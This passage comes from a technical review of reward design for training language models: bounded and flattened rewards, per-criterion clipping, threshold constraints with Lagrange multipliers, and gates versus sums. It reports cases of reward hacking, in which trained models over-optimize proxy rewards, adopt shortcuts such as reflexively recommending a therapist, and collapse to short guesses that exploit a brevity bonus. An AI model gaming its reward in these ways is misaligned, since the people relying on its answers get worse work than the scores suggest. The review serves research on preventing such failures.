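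Flattening also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which makes these results harder to interpret. With PAR, an extra point of raw score near the reference adds 0.25 to the reward, so a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.02 would with the raw score. Five points above the reference, it acts like 0.75. Min–max scaling has a similar effect. If the scores span 20 points, each point adds 0.05, and the coefficient acts like 0.1, the value that improved the win rate in the KL test. Some of the benefit of both methods may therefore come from keeping the model closer to its starting point. The main comparison doesn't show how much, because it used the same coefficient throughout.

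### Why a moving band may not act as a bound

The method that clipped scores to a band did no better than the raw score, although the band always had an upper limit. Fu and colleagues don't test why, but a likely reason is that the limit moves with the average. Suppose the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so scores above 3 get no extra reward. Training makes replies that score 3 more common, which raises the average and lifts the limit above 3, so the model can get more reward by scoring higher. If the running mean covers all of training, the limit still rises, but more slowly. The rewards also keep growing, because the band is centered on the average raw score.

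The range used in min–max scaling also moves, since it is set by the lowest and highest scores seen so far. But a new highest or lowest score widens the range, so each raw point adds less to the reward, which never exceeds 1. PAR's reference scores come from the starting model and stay fixed. This fits the earlier point about length rewards, that a ceiling no longer limits optimization if it rises with the model's own progress.

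### Stable value estimates or less over-optimization

Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards are hard for PPO's extra network, the *critic*, to predict, which leads to erratic predictions and overly aggressive updates. In their experiments, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR. A bounded reward might therefore help by keeping the critic accurate, removing the incentive to exploit the reward model, or both.

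To test how widely the benefit holds, the researchers trained four models on about 43,000 examples from HH-RLHF, another public preference dataset, using several algorithms. GPT-5-nano judged the replies. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons from one PAR run. Their judgments gave win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano's.

With PPO, the raw score led to over-optimization on three of the four models. On Gemma2-9B, the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell, then both collapsed and the win rate reached zero. Llama3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. PAR prevented the collapse on both models. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward.

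Advantage actor–critic (A2C), an older algorithm that also uses a critic, had the same problem on the two Gemma models. On Gemma2-2B, the raw-score run's proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 as the win rate declined, then dropped to 1.7. The win rate ended at 40%, compared with about 74% for PAR. The critic is a more plausible cause of the drop in proxy reward than over-optimization, which would not lower the reward the model was trained on.

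GRPO has no critic, and there PAR helped much less:

- On Gemma2-2B, both rewards were stable.
- On Gemma2-9B, both showed mild over-optimization late in training.
- On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw score fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. PAR had the same problem but ended at about 62%.
- On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

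Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that a stable critic is an important source of PAR's benefit. It doesn't seem to be the only source, since PAR also reduced over-optimization in the Llama run, which had no critic.

The weak effect may also come from how GRPO normalizes rewards. It divides them by each group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences on the flat top of an S-curve and undoes much of the flattening. Fu and colleagues' version of GRPO also applies the KL penalty after this division, so flattening the reward no longer strengthens the penalty. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same amplification in image generation, where it led the model to over-optimize. Running GRPO without the division would help separate the explanations.

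Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, tested PAR separately with GRPO on two Qwen3 models. On HH-RLHF, a judge's average score rose from 0.835 to 0.849 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the 4-billion one, gains of 1.6% and 1.0%. On mathematics, PAR lowered average accuracy by 1.2% for the smaller model and raised it by 0.3% for the larger. The mathematics reward had only two possible values, right or wrong, and with such a reward standard GRPO gives the same advantages with or without an S-curve. The differences in mathematics are therefore probably due to chance, and the gains on HH-RLHF are not much larger.

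An S-curve also can't correct a reward model that ranks two replies in the wrong order, because it never changes their order. A hard ceiling can at least turn the wrong order into a tie when both replies score above it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that many failures start with this kind of ranking mistake. If a bad reply gets a positive advantage, training makes the model more likely to produce it. Their method reduces the influence of replies whose advantage would change sign if the reward model changed slightly, and it had a higher win rate than the alternatives in most of their tests.

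### One bound for the total or one for each aspect

If a transformation of the total score keeps the order of replies, a high score on one aspect can still make up for a low score on another. In the earlier example, where friendliness had half the weight of correctness, a reply with 8 for correctness and 2 for friendliness totalled 9, and a reply with 5 and 10 totalled 10. An S-curve applied to the totals still ranks the second reply higher, and a ceiling of 9 on the total makes them equal. But if friendliness alone is capped at 6, the second reply's total drops to 8 and the more correct reply scores higher.

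*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats Fu and colleagues' method as a remedy for imperfect scores. It studies a different failure, in which a fixed weighted sum steers training towards whichever rewards are easier to earn. In one run, the total reward rose while accuracy dropped, because the format and length rewards were approaching their maximum.

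Wang and colleagues proposed the log-sigmoid score in 2024 to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. It caps the score for each aspect separately. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with two reward models of 220 million parameters each, using data from the same source as HH-RLHF. Because over-optimization can raise the training reward models' scores without improving the responses, they evaluated the results with a larger reward model that was not used in training.

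They first trained for each aspect separately, with KL penalties of different strengths. At every distance from the starting model, the log-sigmoid score gave a higher win rate than the raw score. Flattening can therefore help even when the model stays equally close to its starting point, which matters for interpreting Fu and colleagues' results. Training on the raw score also taught the model shortcuts, such as formatting helpful replies as lists and answering sensitive questions by recommending a therapist or lawyer. The log-sigmoid score made both much less common.

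They then compared the sum of the two log-sigmoid scores with a weighted sum of the raw scores. To make the comparison fair, they tried nine weightings and reported the best. A reply counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both aspects. The log-sigmoid sum did better in PPO training and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 replies.

The log-sigmoid sum's advantage in PPO was greatest when the model had moved far from its starting point, where the weighted sum suffered from over-optimization. It was also ahead when the model had barely moved. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to limiting compensation between aspects, since there was little over-optimization to prevent. The replies support this explanation, because a reply's two scores tended to be similar with the log-sigmoid sum, while one was often much higher than the other with the weighted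 sum. This is direct evidence that separate ceilings improve balance, although it covers only two aspects and one small model.

The reference levels replace the weights in setting the balance between aspects. For example, a lower reference for harmlessness makes that score level off sooner and leaves more of the incentive on helpfulness. A badly chosen level can give worse results than the raw score, as happened in a test on helpfulness alone that used zero as the reference for every prompt. Subtracting a reference without applying the flattening curve made no difference.

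In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the win rate still declined with the log-sigmoid score and finished at 47.6%, slightly below the starting model. One possible reason is the score's higher reference, the level that about 85% of the starting model's replies fall below. If this level is one point above an average reply, the reward for a reply three points above average rises by about 0.12 per extra point, compared with 0.05 under PAR. The log-sigmoid score also has no floor, so very bad replies can produce large negative rewards that are hard for the critic to predict. The comparison used one KL setting and only one overall score, so it doesn't test the log-sigmoid score as a way to combine aspects.

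*LongR* (2026) provides a little evidence on floors from a different task, reasoning over long documents. It trains models with a reward that can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Adding a floor of −1 raised the overall test score from 36.23 to 36.98. The gain is small, but it appeared in all five subsets of the test.

### Limiting the influence of each criterion

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rewards with many more parts. Developers often use a language model as a judge to check each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria the reply should satisfy. In this study, the judge gives a positive score for each criterion the reply appears to meet and a negative score for each one it doesn't, with scores further from zero when the judge is more confident. The reward is the average of these scores.

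Even with equal weights, a criterion's influence depends on its *gain*, the difference between the average scores of replies that satisfy it and replies that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so some criteria counted several times as much as others.

Fan and colleagues found that rescaling every criterion to make all the gains equal made the rankings worse, even though they used the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. The rankings got worse because rescaling also magnifies noise. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and both scores vary by about 3 for unrelated reasons, that variation is 15% of the first gain but 150% of the second.

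The paper's own method leaves the gains unchanged and limits extreme scores. For each prompt, it divides all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips every score to lie between the two medians. Suppose reply A satisfies two of three criteria and scores 8, 7 and −6, while reply B satisfies only one and scores −5, −7 and 30. The raw averages are 3 for A and 6 for B, so B wins despite satisfying fewer criteria, because the judge is very confident about one of them. Clipping to the medians, −6 and 8, leaves A's average at 3 and lowers B's to −1.

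The table gives the percentage of groups that each rule ranked entirely correctly, for two judges and two datasets. The last column gives the quality of Mistral-7B's writing, on a scale from 10 to 100, after GRPO training with each rule.

| Rule | Mistral-7B judge, PointRubric | Mistral-7B judge, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B judge, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B judge, RubricHub-6 | WritingBench after training |
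|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| Pass or fail | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 | Not trained |
| S-curve | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 | 48.5 |
| Clipped scores | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 | 52.2 |

Pass-or-fail scores do badly mainly because they create many ties. The S-curve does no better than the raw scores in most columns because its scale doesn't suit the judge. The curve is almost flat beyond five points from zero, so most of Mistral-7B's scores end up close to 0 or 1.

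Clipping usually improves the rankings. On a separate set of PointRubric test questions with equal weights, it raised the share from 75.8% to 80.2% with the Mistral judge but lowered it from 81.6% to 81.0% with the stronger Qwen judge. Replacing equal weights with the dataset's official importance weights made the rankings worse in four of ten settings.

The training result is stronger evidence. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using the Qwen judge and three random seeds per rule. From the untrained model's score of 43.3, training on raw scores added 2.5 points and training on clipped scores added 8.9, with standard deviations across seeds below half a point. Clipping was the only difference between the two rules, and it improved scores under GRPO, where PAR had little effect. Clipping each criterion before adding can change which reply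 in a group is best, which a single curve applied to the total can't do.

Engineers also cap each property's score before combining the scores, but they set their limits at what is good enough. Fan and colleagues base theirs on the judge's scores for each group of replies, so the limits move as the model improves, like the band that failed in Fu and colleagues' test. These moving limits keep one criterion from outweighing the others at any given moment, but they don't give training a stopping point. A high score on one criterion can also still make up for a low score on another, as in the capped sum for the tyre batches.

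*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reweights the aspects during training instead of clipping their scores. It multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of the range between the aspect's minimum and maximum that its current average has covered, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, an aspect at 95% of its range keeps 5% of its weight, while one at 40% keeps 60%. In mathematics training that also rewarded short replies and, in some runs, correct formatting, this method gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, although each configuration was trained only once. The easier aspects stayed close to the levels they had already reached, but the method doesn't guarantee this because it sets no minimum score for any aspect.

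## Experiments that hold several aspects at thresholds

Capping or reweighting the scores changes how strongly training pushes each aspect, but it doesn't let the developer choose the level at which an aspect ends up. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues ran the first direct test of choosing those levels explicitly. They gave each aspect its own threshold and trained a language model to stop at those thresholds. Their method is close to the engineers' use of targets, except that the thresholds apply to averages over many replies and no rule rejects a reply that fails on one aspect.

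### A dialogue model with two rewards

The experiment used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 received up to five lines from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday human conversations, and generated the next line. Two scores compared this line with the real one. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrases. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

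Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used the average of six automatic measures to stand in for true quality. Three measure overlap with the real line, and three measure the variety and length of the model's text. The researchers chose this average because optimizing either reward too far lowers it, not because it represents what people prefer. METEOR also measures overlap with the real line, so it is more closely related to the average than a reward model may be to human judgement. The experiment can test whether thresholds protect a known measure of quality, but not whether people would like the resulting replies.

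### Finding the proxy points

The researchers first trained GPT-2 on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and repeated each run with five random seeds. As each reward increased, the evaluation metric rose until the reward reached its proxy point, then fell.

Proxy points measured this way can mislead when the rewards are correlated, because training on one also changes the other. Suppose two scores, x and y, both favour long replies, so that a high value of both does extra damage, and true quality is

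6x + 6y − x² − y² − xy

If training raises x while y stays at 0, quality peaks at x = 3. If y rises half as fast as x, quality peaks at about x = 2.6, and if they rise at the same rate, it peaks at x = 2. The best combination is 2 for both scores, with a quality of 12. A developer who found the best value of each score while the other stayed at 0 would set both thresholds at 3 and get a quality of only 9.

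Moskovitz and colleagues therefore looked for a joint proxy point. They plotted the yardstick against both scores for all the runs, fitted a curved surface and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. They used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The peak was a prediction, since no run had reached it, but thresholds based on it later gave better results than thresholds measured one reward at a time.

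### Five objectives

The researchers then compared several ways to use the thresholds. Closeness below means a low KL divergence from the starting model.

| Objective | What training maximizes | Condition on each aspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | None | Worse than "at least" and "exactly" |
| Squared distance | Minus the weighted squared distances from the thresholds | None | Worse than "at least" and "exactly" |
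| "At most" | The weighted sum | Average no higher than its threshold | Stayed below the thresholds, but unstable |
| "At least" | Closeness | Average no lower than its threshold | Second best |
| "Exactly" | Closeness | Average equal to its threshold | Slightly better than "at least" by the end |

The squared-distance objective may have suffered from comparing single replies with a target that suits an average. The intent score of a single reply can only be 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, the squared distance is 0.27 for a reply with the right intent and 0.23 for one with the wrong intent. If training applies the formula to each reply, as Moskovitz and colleagues write it, the objective slightly favours the wrong intent. A threshold of 0.48 on the average makes more sense, because it corresponds to a matching intent in about 48% of replies.

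In the "at least" version, training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of replies, and each reply gets a METEOR score, an intent score and a closeness score.
2. For each aspect, training compares the average score with the threshold. If METEOR averages 0.18, it is 0.05 short, so its Lagrange multiplier rises. If METEOR averages 0.25, the multiplier falls.
3. An S-curve converts each multiplier to a weight w between 0 and 1, which stops it from growing without limit.
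4. PPO updates the model using the combined advantage (2 − w₁ − w₂)A₀ + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂, where A₀ is the advantage for closeness and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two aspects.

When both aspects are far below their thresholds, their weights might be 0.9 each, which leaves 0.2 for closeness to the starting model. Once both are well above, their weights might fall to 0.1 each, which leaves 1.8 for closeness, so training pulls the model back towards where it started. In the "exactly" version, the aspects' weights range from −1 to 1, so training can also push an aspect down when it is too high.

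As Moskovitz and colleagues had predicted, the "at least" version's intent score kept rising past the proxy point, which may explain why it finished slightly behind. In the "at most" version, training must maximize the same scores that it must hold down. The researchers attribute its poor result to this conflict and show a run in which the scores and multipliers swung widely, a pattern that averages over several runs can hide.

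### How exact the thresholds must be

With thresholds 10% lower, the "exactly" version improved faster at first but levelled off at lower quality. With thresholds 10% higher, training neglected closeness and raised the rewards past the point where they were useful. A 10% change is only 0.023 on the METEOR scale, so the method needs fairly accurate proxy points.

The thresholds made the length of training less critical. The researchers tuned the weighted sum and the "exactly" version for runs of 128,000 steps, then trained both for three times as long, and the "exactly" version was more stable. Fixed weights that suit a short run can harm a longer one because they keep rewarding the same increases.

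Finding a proxy point, however, requires some access to true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find theirs, and gave the weighted sum and the squared-distance objective ten tuning runs each to keep the comparison fair. They also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run with a search method called Nelder–Mead, which tested a few pairs of thresholds, checked the yardstick for each, and replaced the worst pair with a more promising one. This did well with 256,000 steps, while ten full-length runs plus a final one would take about 1.4 million.

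The search still needed the yardstick, and it sometimes stopped at a local peak. It also had to start close to the untrained model's scores, because otherwise it proposed pairs that the model couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that few pairs were reachable in their setting, which made a good one easier to find, and that the method needs testing with more than two rewards.

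### Thresholds while the model writes

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, avoids the search for a peak, because it needs only a minimum for each secondary aspect.

The researchers set the minimum harmlessness score at −12, above which GPT-4 had judged over 90% of replies harmless. To choose this threshold, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 replies to each prompt, then sorted the replies into six bins by score. A developer could repeat this with a few hundred human judgements, which is much cheaper than ten training runs.

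SITAlign applies the threshold each time the model chooses a token:

1. It takes ten likely next tokens.
2. For each one, it has a baseline model continue the reply, and scores the result on every aspect.
3. It estimates a multiplier for each secondary aspect. The multiplier is zero if the aspect is already above its minimum.
4. It raises the probability of tokens that lead to high scores on the main aspect and on any aspect with a positive multiplier.

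A calculation in one step replaces the gradual adjustment used in training, because there is no time for repeated updates between tokens.

The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which chooses tokens using a weighted combination of the aspects. GPT-4 judged each method's replies against a baseline model's. SITAlign's win–tie rate for helpfulness, the share of comparisons that it won or tied, was 22.3% higher than MOD's. In a second task, with a minimum for humour, this rate was about 10% higher than MOD's.

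These gains are hard to interpret because MOD had higher win–tie rates on the aspects with a minimum. The two methods balanced the aspects differently, and MOD with more weight on helpfulness might have closed the gap. SITAlign showed the same trade-off when a higher minimum for harmlessness reduced its helpfulness. The minimum was also modest, as it corresponded to a win–tie rate of 50% for harmlessness, meaning that GPT-4 rated half of the replies as less harmless than the baseline's.

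GPT-4 helped set the threshold and then judged the results, so any flaw in its judgment would affect both. The results support thresholds as a way to choose a compromise. The researchers leave the effect of satisficing on over-optimization to future work, so the experiments don't show whether thresholds prevent the damage that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Constrained training for safety

Most later work with multipliers concerns safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the standard form, known as Safe RLHF. One model learns to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Training maximizes helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average harm score below a threshold.

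Because the limit applies to an average, a model can meet it and still occasionally produce very harmful responses. Two successors tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) swaps the roles by maximizing safety and holding helpfulness above a minimum. In a test with about 74,000 training examples, each with two candidate replies, the minimum was −0.647. The starting model averaged −0.887 for helpfulness. After training, it averaged −0.648 on the training examples and −0.629 on about 7,000 test examples, and its safety score also rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The method hit its threshold, but the scores come from the learned reward models that guided the training, so they can't show whether training over-optimized those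 models.

In the same paper's formula, aspects affect each other through the covariance of their scores, as in Lu and Jiang's analysis of weighted sums. Raising the multiplier on one aspect can therefore push a correlated aspect past its threshold. If two aspects are near duplicates, many combinations of multipliers work about equally well, so training has no single combination to converge to.

### Whether training settles

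A multiplier grows only after an aspect falls below its threshold, so it can overcorrect. It keeps growing until the aspect recovers, and by then it is large enough to push the aspect well past the threshold. The multiplier then shrinks for too long, and the aspect drops below the threshold again.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple system. Let x be the model's distance from the balance point and y the multiplier's. If each step adds 0.1y to x and subtracts 0.1x from y, the pair spirals away from the balance point, and its distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over 100 steps. Theory usually guarantees only that the average over all steps of a standard method approaches the balance point, but developers release the last model.

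Their remedy predicts the next change in both the model and the multipliers, and uses the prediction to correct the actual update. This damps the circling. They prove that the final model then converges to the best solution under three main assumptions:

- some model can exceed every threshold with room to spare;
- the rewards are bounded;
- the starting model gives every possible reply at least a small probability.

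The proof treats the model as free to give any reply any probability. For a real neural network, the paper proves only that training ends near the best solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The first assumption also fails if a developer sets thresholds that no model can meet together, as happened when the Nelder–Mead search started from random pairs. Convergence makes the thresholds easier to enforce, but a developer can still choose the wrong ones.

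Other researchers change the weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1, so a badly violated constraint can make up most of the training signal without increasing the total weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while average harm is above its threshold. This removes one cause of oscillation, but the developer again has to choose a weight.

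### Independent tests

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the "exactly" version on a larger model, Alpaca-7B. They used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxy models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. To set the threshold, they ran PPO several times, noted where the gold score began to fall and used the most cautious value.

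The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Training was unstable, and reply lengths varied more erratically than with any other method compared. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimization starts.

Another of their measurements suggests why. They paired each reply from ordinary PPO runs with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same reply. When the PPO reply contained only tokens that were plausible given the proxy's training data, the proxy and gold models agreed in 72 to 76% of cases. For other PPO replies, they agreed in only 58 to 62%, and these replies became more common as training went on. Two trained models can therefore have the same average proxy score but very different true quality, because one of them gets its score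 from replies that the proxy can't judge well.

In theory, the "exactly" objective should still settle on one model, the one closest to the starting point among those that meet the threshold. The continuing drift suggests that training hadn't settled.

This is a useful warning but not a full replication. Dai and colleagues used only one reward, so they didn't test whether thresholds can balance several aspects. They also clipped the multipliers because the original smooth curve responded too slowly in their shorter runs. They tested the method as a rival to their own, which penalizes tokens that are unlikely given the proxy's training data and did best in their comparison.

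Lu and Jiang ran a second test, using GRPO with several aspects. Their constrained method starts every multiplier at zero. It calculates a separate advantage for each aspect, multiplies it by that aspect's multiplier and adds the results. The method preserved accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B, but it and every other method they compared failed on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. In an experiment from October 2026, a constrained method collapsed. Results for the method outside the original paper are therefore mixed.

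### Reasoning models with a length target

Reply length is the clearest case of a two-sided target already in use. Aggarwal and Welleck tested their models at requested lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. At the two shortest lengths, the models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate in mathematics than with an earlier method that cuts the model off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to make it continue. Training with a target taught the models to fit their reasoning into the requested length, whereas a cut-off often interrupts it.

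The reported 3% error in length for mathematics compares the average length with the requested one, so replies that are too long and too short cancel out. The paper also plots the lengths of individual replies, which were usually close to the request. The larger errors in other subjects came mainly from requests for long reasoning on questions that didn't need it, such as tests of factual knowledge.

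A reward can penalize misses on one side of a target more than on the other. *BudgetThinker* (2025) measures the deviation as a fraction of the requested length and penalizes overshooting more heavily than falling short. Giving a desirability function different exponents on each side of the target would have a similar effect. *BudgetThinker*'s training starts with a generous budget, reduces it in stages, and ends with a mixture of budgets so that the model doesn't forget the earlier ones.

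Aggarwal and Welleck's penalty applies to each reply, but the developer has to choose its weight. *LACONIC* replaces the fixed penalty with a multiplier on the average length of each batch, so the developer doesn't have to guess how heavily to penalize each token.

These results show that training can hit a target with only a small loss of accuracy. They provide little evidence about over-optimization, because a program counts tokens exactly and the user decides how many are enough, whereas a helpfulness score is an inexact measure and the user doesn't specify what score is enough.

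### From weights to thresholds

Thresholds on averages are more closely related to the weighted sum than they first appear. Suppose training maximizes closeness to the starting model while holding two aspects at their thresholds. By the same mathematics that Li, Ju and Shroff use, the ideal solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂)

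where μ₁ and μ₂ are the final multipliers. Ideal training on a weighted sum with a KL penalty of strength β gives the same formula, with w₁/β and w₂/β in place of the multipliers. So for every pair of thresholds that a model can meet, there is a pair of weights that leads to the same model, although an "exactly" constraint may need a negative weight. The developer has two numbers to choose either way. A ceiling on each reply's score is different, because it changes the reward itself and can lead to models that no weighted sum of the original scores would produce.

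A threshold on a single aspect, the case Dai and colleagues tested, only determines how far training goes, much as early stopping does. When several aspects have thresholds, these also determine the balance between them. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that stopping the whole run early works badly with several aspects, because each one stops being a good guide at a different value. Their constrained methods also had the best results over the course of training, although fixed weights could in theory have produced the same models. They suggest that adjusting the weights during training helps it reach those models, and that even the right final weights might not work if they stayed fixed from the start.

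Developers therefore have to tune thresholds instead of weights, which is an improvement when someone already knows what level is acceptable. The user or a policy can set a token budget or a maximum rate of harmful replies, and that limit means the same thing after a developer adds another aspect or trains for longer, whereas the right weight can change in both cases.

Proxy points are harder to set because they depend on where the score stops tracking quality. Finding one requires checks against true quality, and a 10% error was enough to reduce performance in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment. The point can also move if training produces a new kind of reply that the reward model scores incorrectly. Developers who use thresholds to prevent over-optimization would have to keep checking true quality after the proxy score has levelled off.

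## Experiments with all-must-pass rules and gates

All-must-pass rules and gates apply to each reply, unlike thresholds on averages. Li and colleagues compared both with the plain sum in October 2026. They used pass-or-fail scores, for which the minimum equals the geometric mean, so their trial of the minimum appears to be the nearest test so far of the engineers' overall desirability on ordinary language-model tasks. On Qwen models, the minimum did about as badly as the sum when the second aspect was brevity, while the gate kept most of the accuracy.

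### Why a sum drives training to the easier aspect

Li and colleagues' simplified model has three kinds of reply. A useless reply is neither correct nor short. A guess is always short and is correct with probability η. A real attempt is both correct and short with the same probability η. Otherwise it is too long, and then it is correct with probability ρ.

If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, real attempts are correct 91% of the time and guesses only 10%. But if each aspect is worth one point, a guess averages 1.10 points and a real attempt 1.01. The gap is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so it disappears only if real attempts never fail or if correctness and brevity always come together.

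This gap is the basis of the theorem that training ends in guessing under any rule that treats the two aspects alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. The proof follows GRPO's average update and also assumes that the reward never falls when an aspect improves. Within a group, a reply with a higher reward never gets a lower advantage, so the kind of reply that tends to get more reward also gets a larger advantage on average.

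The decline can start late. If the model begins with 45% real attempts and 5% guesses, real attempts become more common at first while useless replies disappear, but then guesses take over. If correctness is worth nine times as much as brevity, the model's true value rises and then falls to 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a model that always makes real attempts.

The minimum and the product, which the theorem doesn't cover, reward guesses and real attempts equally often. By the argument Li and colleagues use for similar ties, training then keeps whichever was more common at the start. They prove that, with a gate on correctness, training leads to real attempts from any starting point, as long as real attempts sometimes succeed.

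### A bonus for short replies

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with no KL penalty and a maximum of 512 tokens per reply. The correctness and brevity scores were the same as in the Qwen3-1.7B example, with a brevity limit of 200 tokens. The gate gave 0 for a wrong reply, 0.5 for a correct but long one, and 1 for a correct and short one. The researchers tested each model on 1,498 new problems, with four replies to each.

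| Training reward | Problems solved within four tries | Average length in tokens | Replies both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Weighted sum (0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity) | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Constrained method | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

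Both sums, the minimum and the constrained method all produced nine-token replies with a guess and no working. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate shortened replies by 44% and lowered the share of problems solved by about five percentage points. Short wrong replies still rose from about 8% to 37% of all replies. Under the gate, a wrong reply gets no reward at any length, so there is no incentive for the model to keep working on a problem it will get wrong.

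The constrained method, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, maximized correctness while requiring at least half of the replies to be short. Once guesses had pushed the share of short replies above half, the multiplier on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Accuracy never recovered, probably because the model had stopped writing the longer solutions that training could have reinforced. A developer worried about correctness would put the threshold on correctness instead, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

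Several other remedies also failed. A weak KL penalty made no difference, and one strong enough to prevent guessing also prevented learning. The sum of log-sigmoid scores collapsed like the plain sum because GRPO gives both rules the same advantages when scores are pass-or-fail. This result is therefore not evidence against log-sigmoid scores when an aspect has many levels.

### Why the minimum failed

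The last column of the table is also each model's average reward under the minimum. The model trained with the minimum earned 0.205, while the model trained with the gate would have earned 0.332. Training with the minimum therefore failed to find a model that scores higher under the minimum itself.

A likely reason is that only 0.3% of replies were both correct and short at the start, so a group of eight had at most a 2.4% chance of containing one. Groups without one gave no training signal. Solving more problems would not have helped much. Even after full training on correctness, only 11.8% of replies met both conditions, because most correct replies were too long. A bare guess was right about 20% of the time, so guessing was an improvement under the minimum, but a model that only guesses produces nothing better for training to reinforce. The gate gives half the reward for a correct but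 long reply, so the model can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

The minimum did much better on two Llama models, which learned to reason within their limit of 128 tokens. With the minimum, their accuracy on a single try was between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for the gate and 0.77 for correctness alone. The plain sum also avoided collapse on the larger model. Before training, both Llama models had solved about half of the problems in their set, while Qwen3-4B had solved 5% of its own. As a result, many more of the Llama models' early replies could earn a reward. This is the engineers' plateau problem again, since a rule that rewards only complete success works best when the starting point is already close to it.

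### Would a different length score have helped?

An engineer could also have given the brevity score a lower limit, for example by accepting only replies of 100 to 199 tokens. A nine-token guess would then earn nothing. The model could still pad a guess to 100 tokens, but it could use those tokens for reasoning instead, which would earn more whenever it made a correct answer more likely. The Llama results show that useful reasoning can fit in a short reply.

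A lower limit would not fix the sum, because a padded wrong reply would still earn the point for length. Rewards from the minimum would also be no less rare at the start.

A gradual upper limit might have helped more. Suppose the length score is 1 up to 200 tokens and falls in a straight line to 0 at 512, as in Derringer and Suich's formula for properties that should be small. A correct reply of 310 tokens then has a length score of 0.65 and an overall desirability of 0.80. If real attempts of that length succeeded half the time, they would average about 0.40, twice as much as the guesses. Li and colleagues tried neither change. Their result is evidence against strict pass-or-fail limits for a model that seldom meets them, and weaker evidence against desirability functions in general.

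### Why a small weight can disappear

The weighted sum in the table collapsed even though it gave correctness nine times the weight of brevity, so the simpler solution of reducing brevity's weight may not be enough. The low weight did not prevent the collapse because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

Take a group of eight replies in which none is correct and two are short. If brevity has weight w, the short replies earn w and the others earn 0. The group's average is w/4 and its standard deviation is 0.433w, so each short reply gets an advantage of

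(w − w/4) / 0.433w = 1.73

When a group contains no correct reply, the brevity weight w cancels, so a short guess is reinforced equally whether w is 1 or 0.001. A small weight limits the reinforcement of brevity only in groups with a correct reply, which are uncommon on hard problems.

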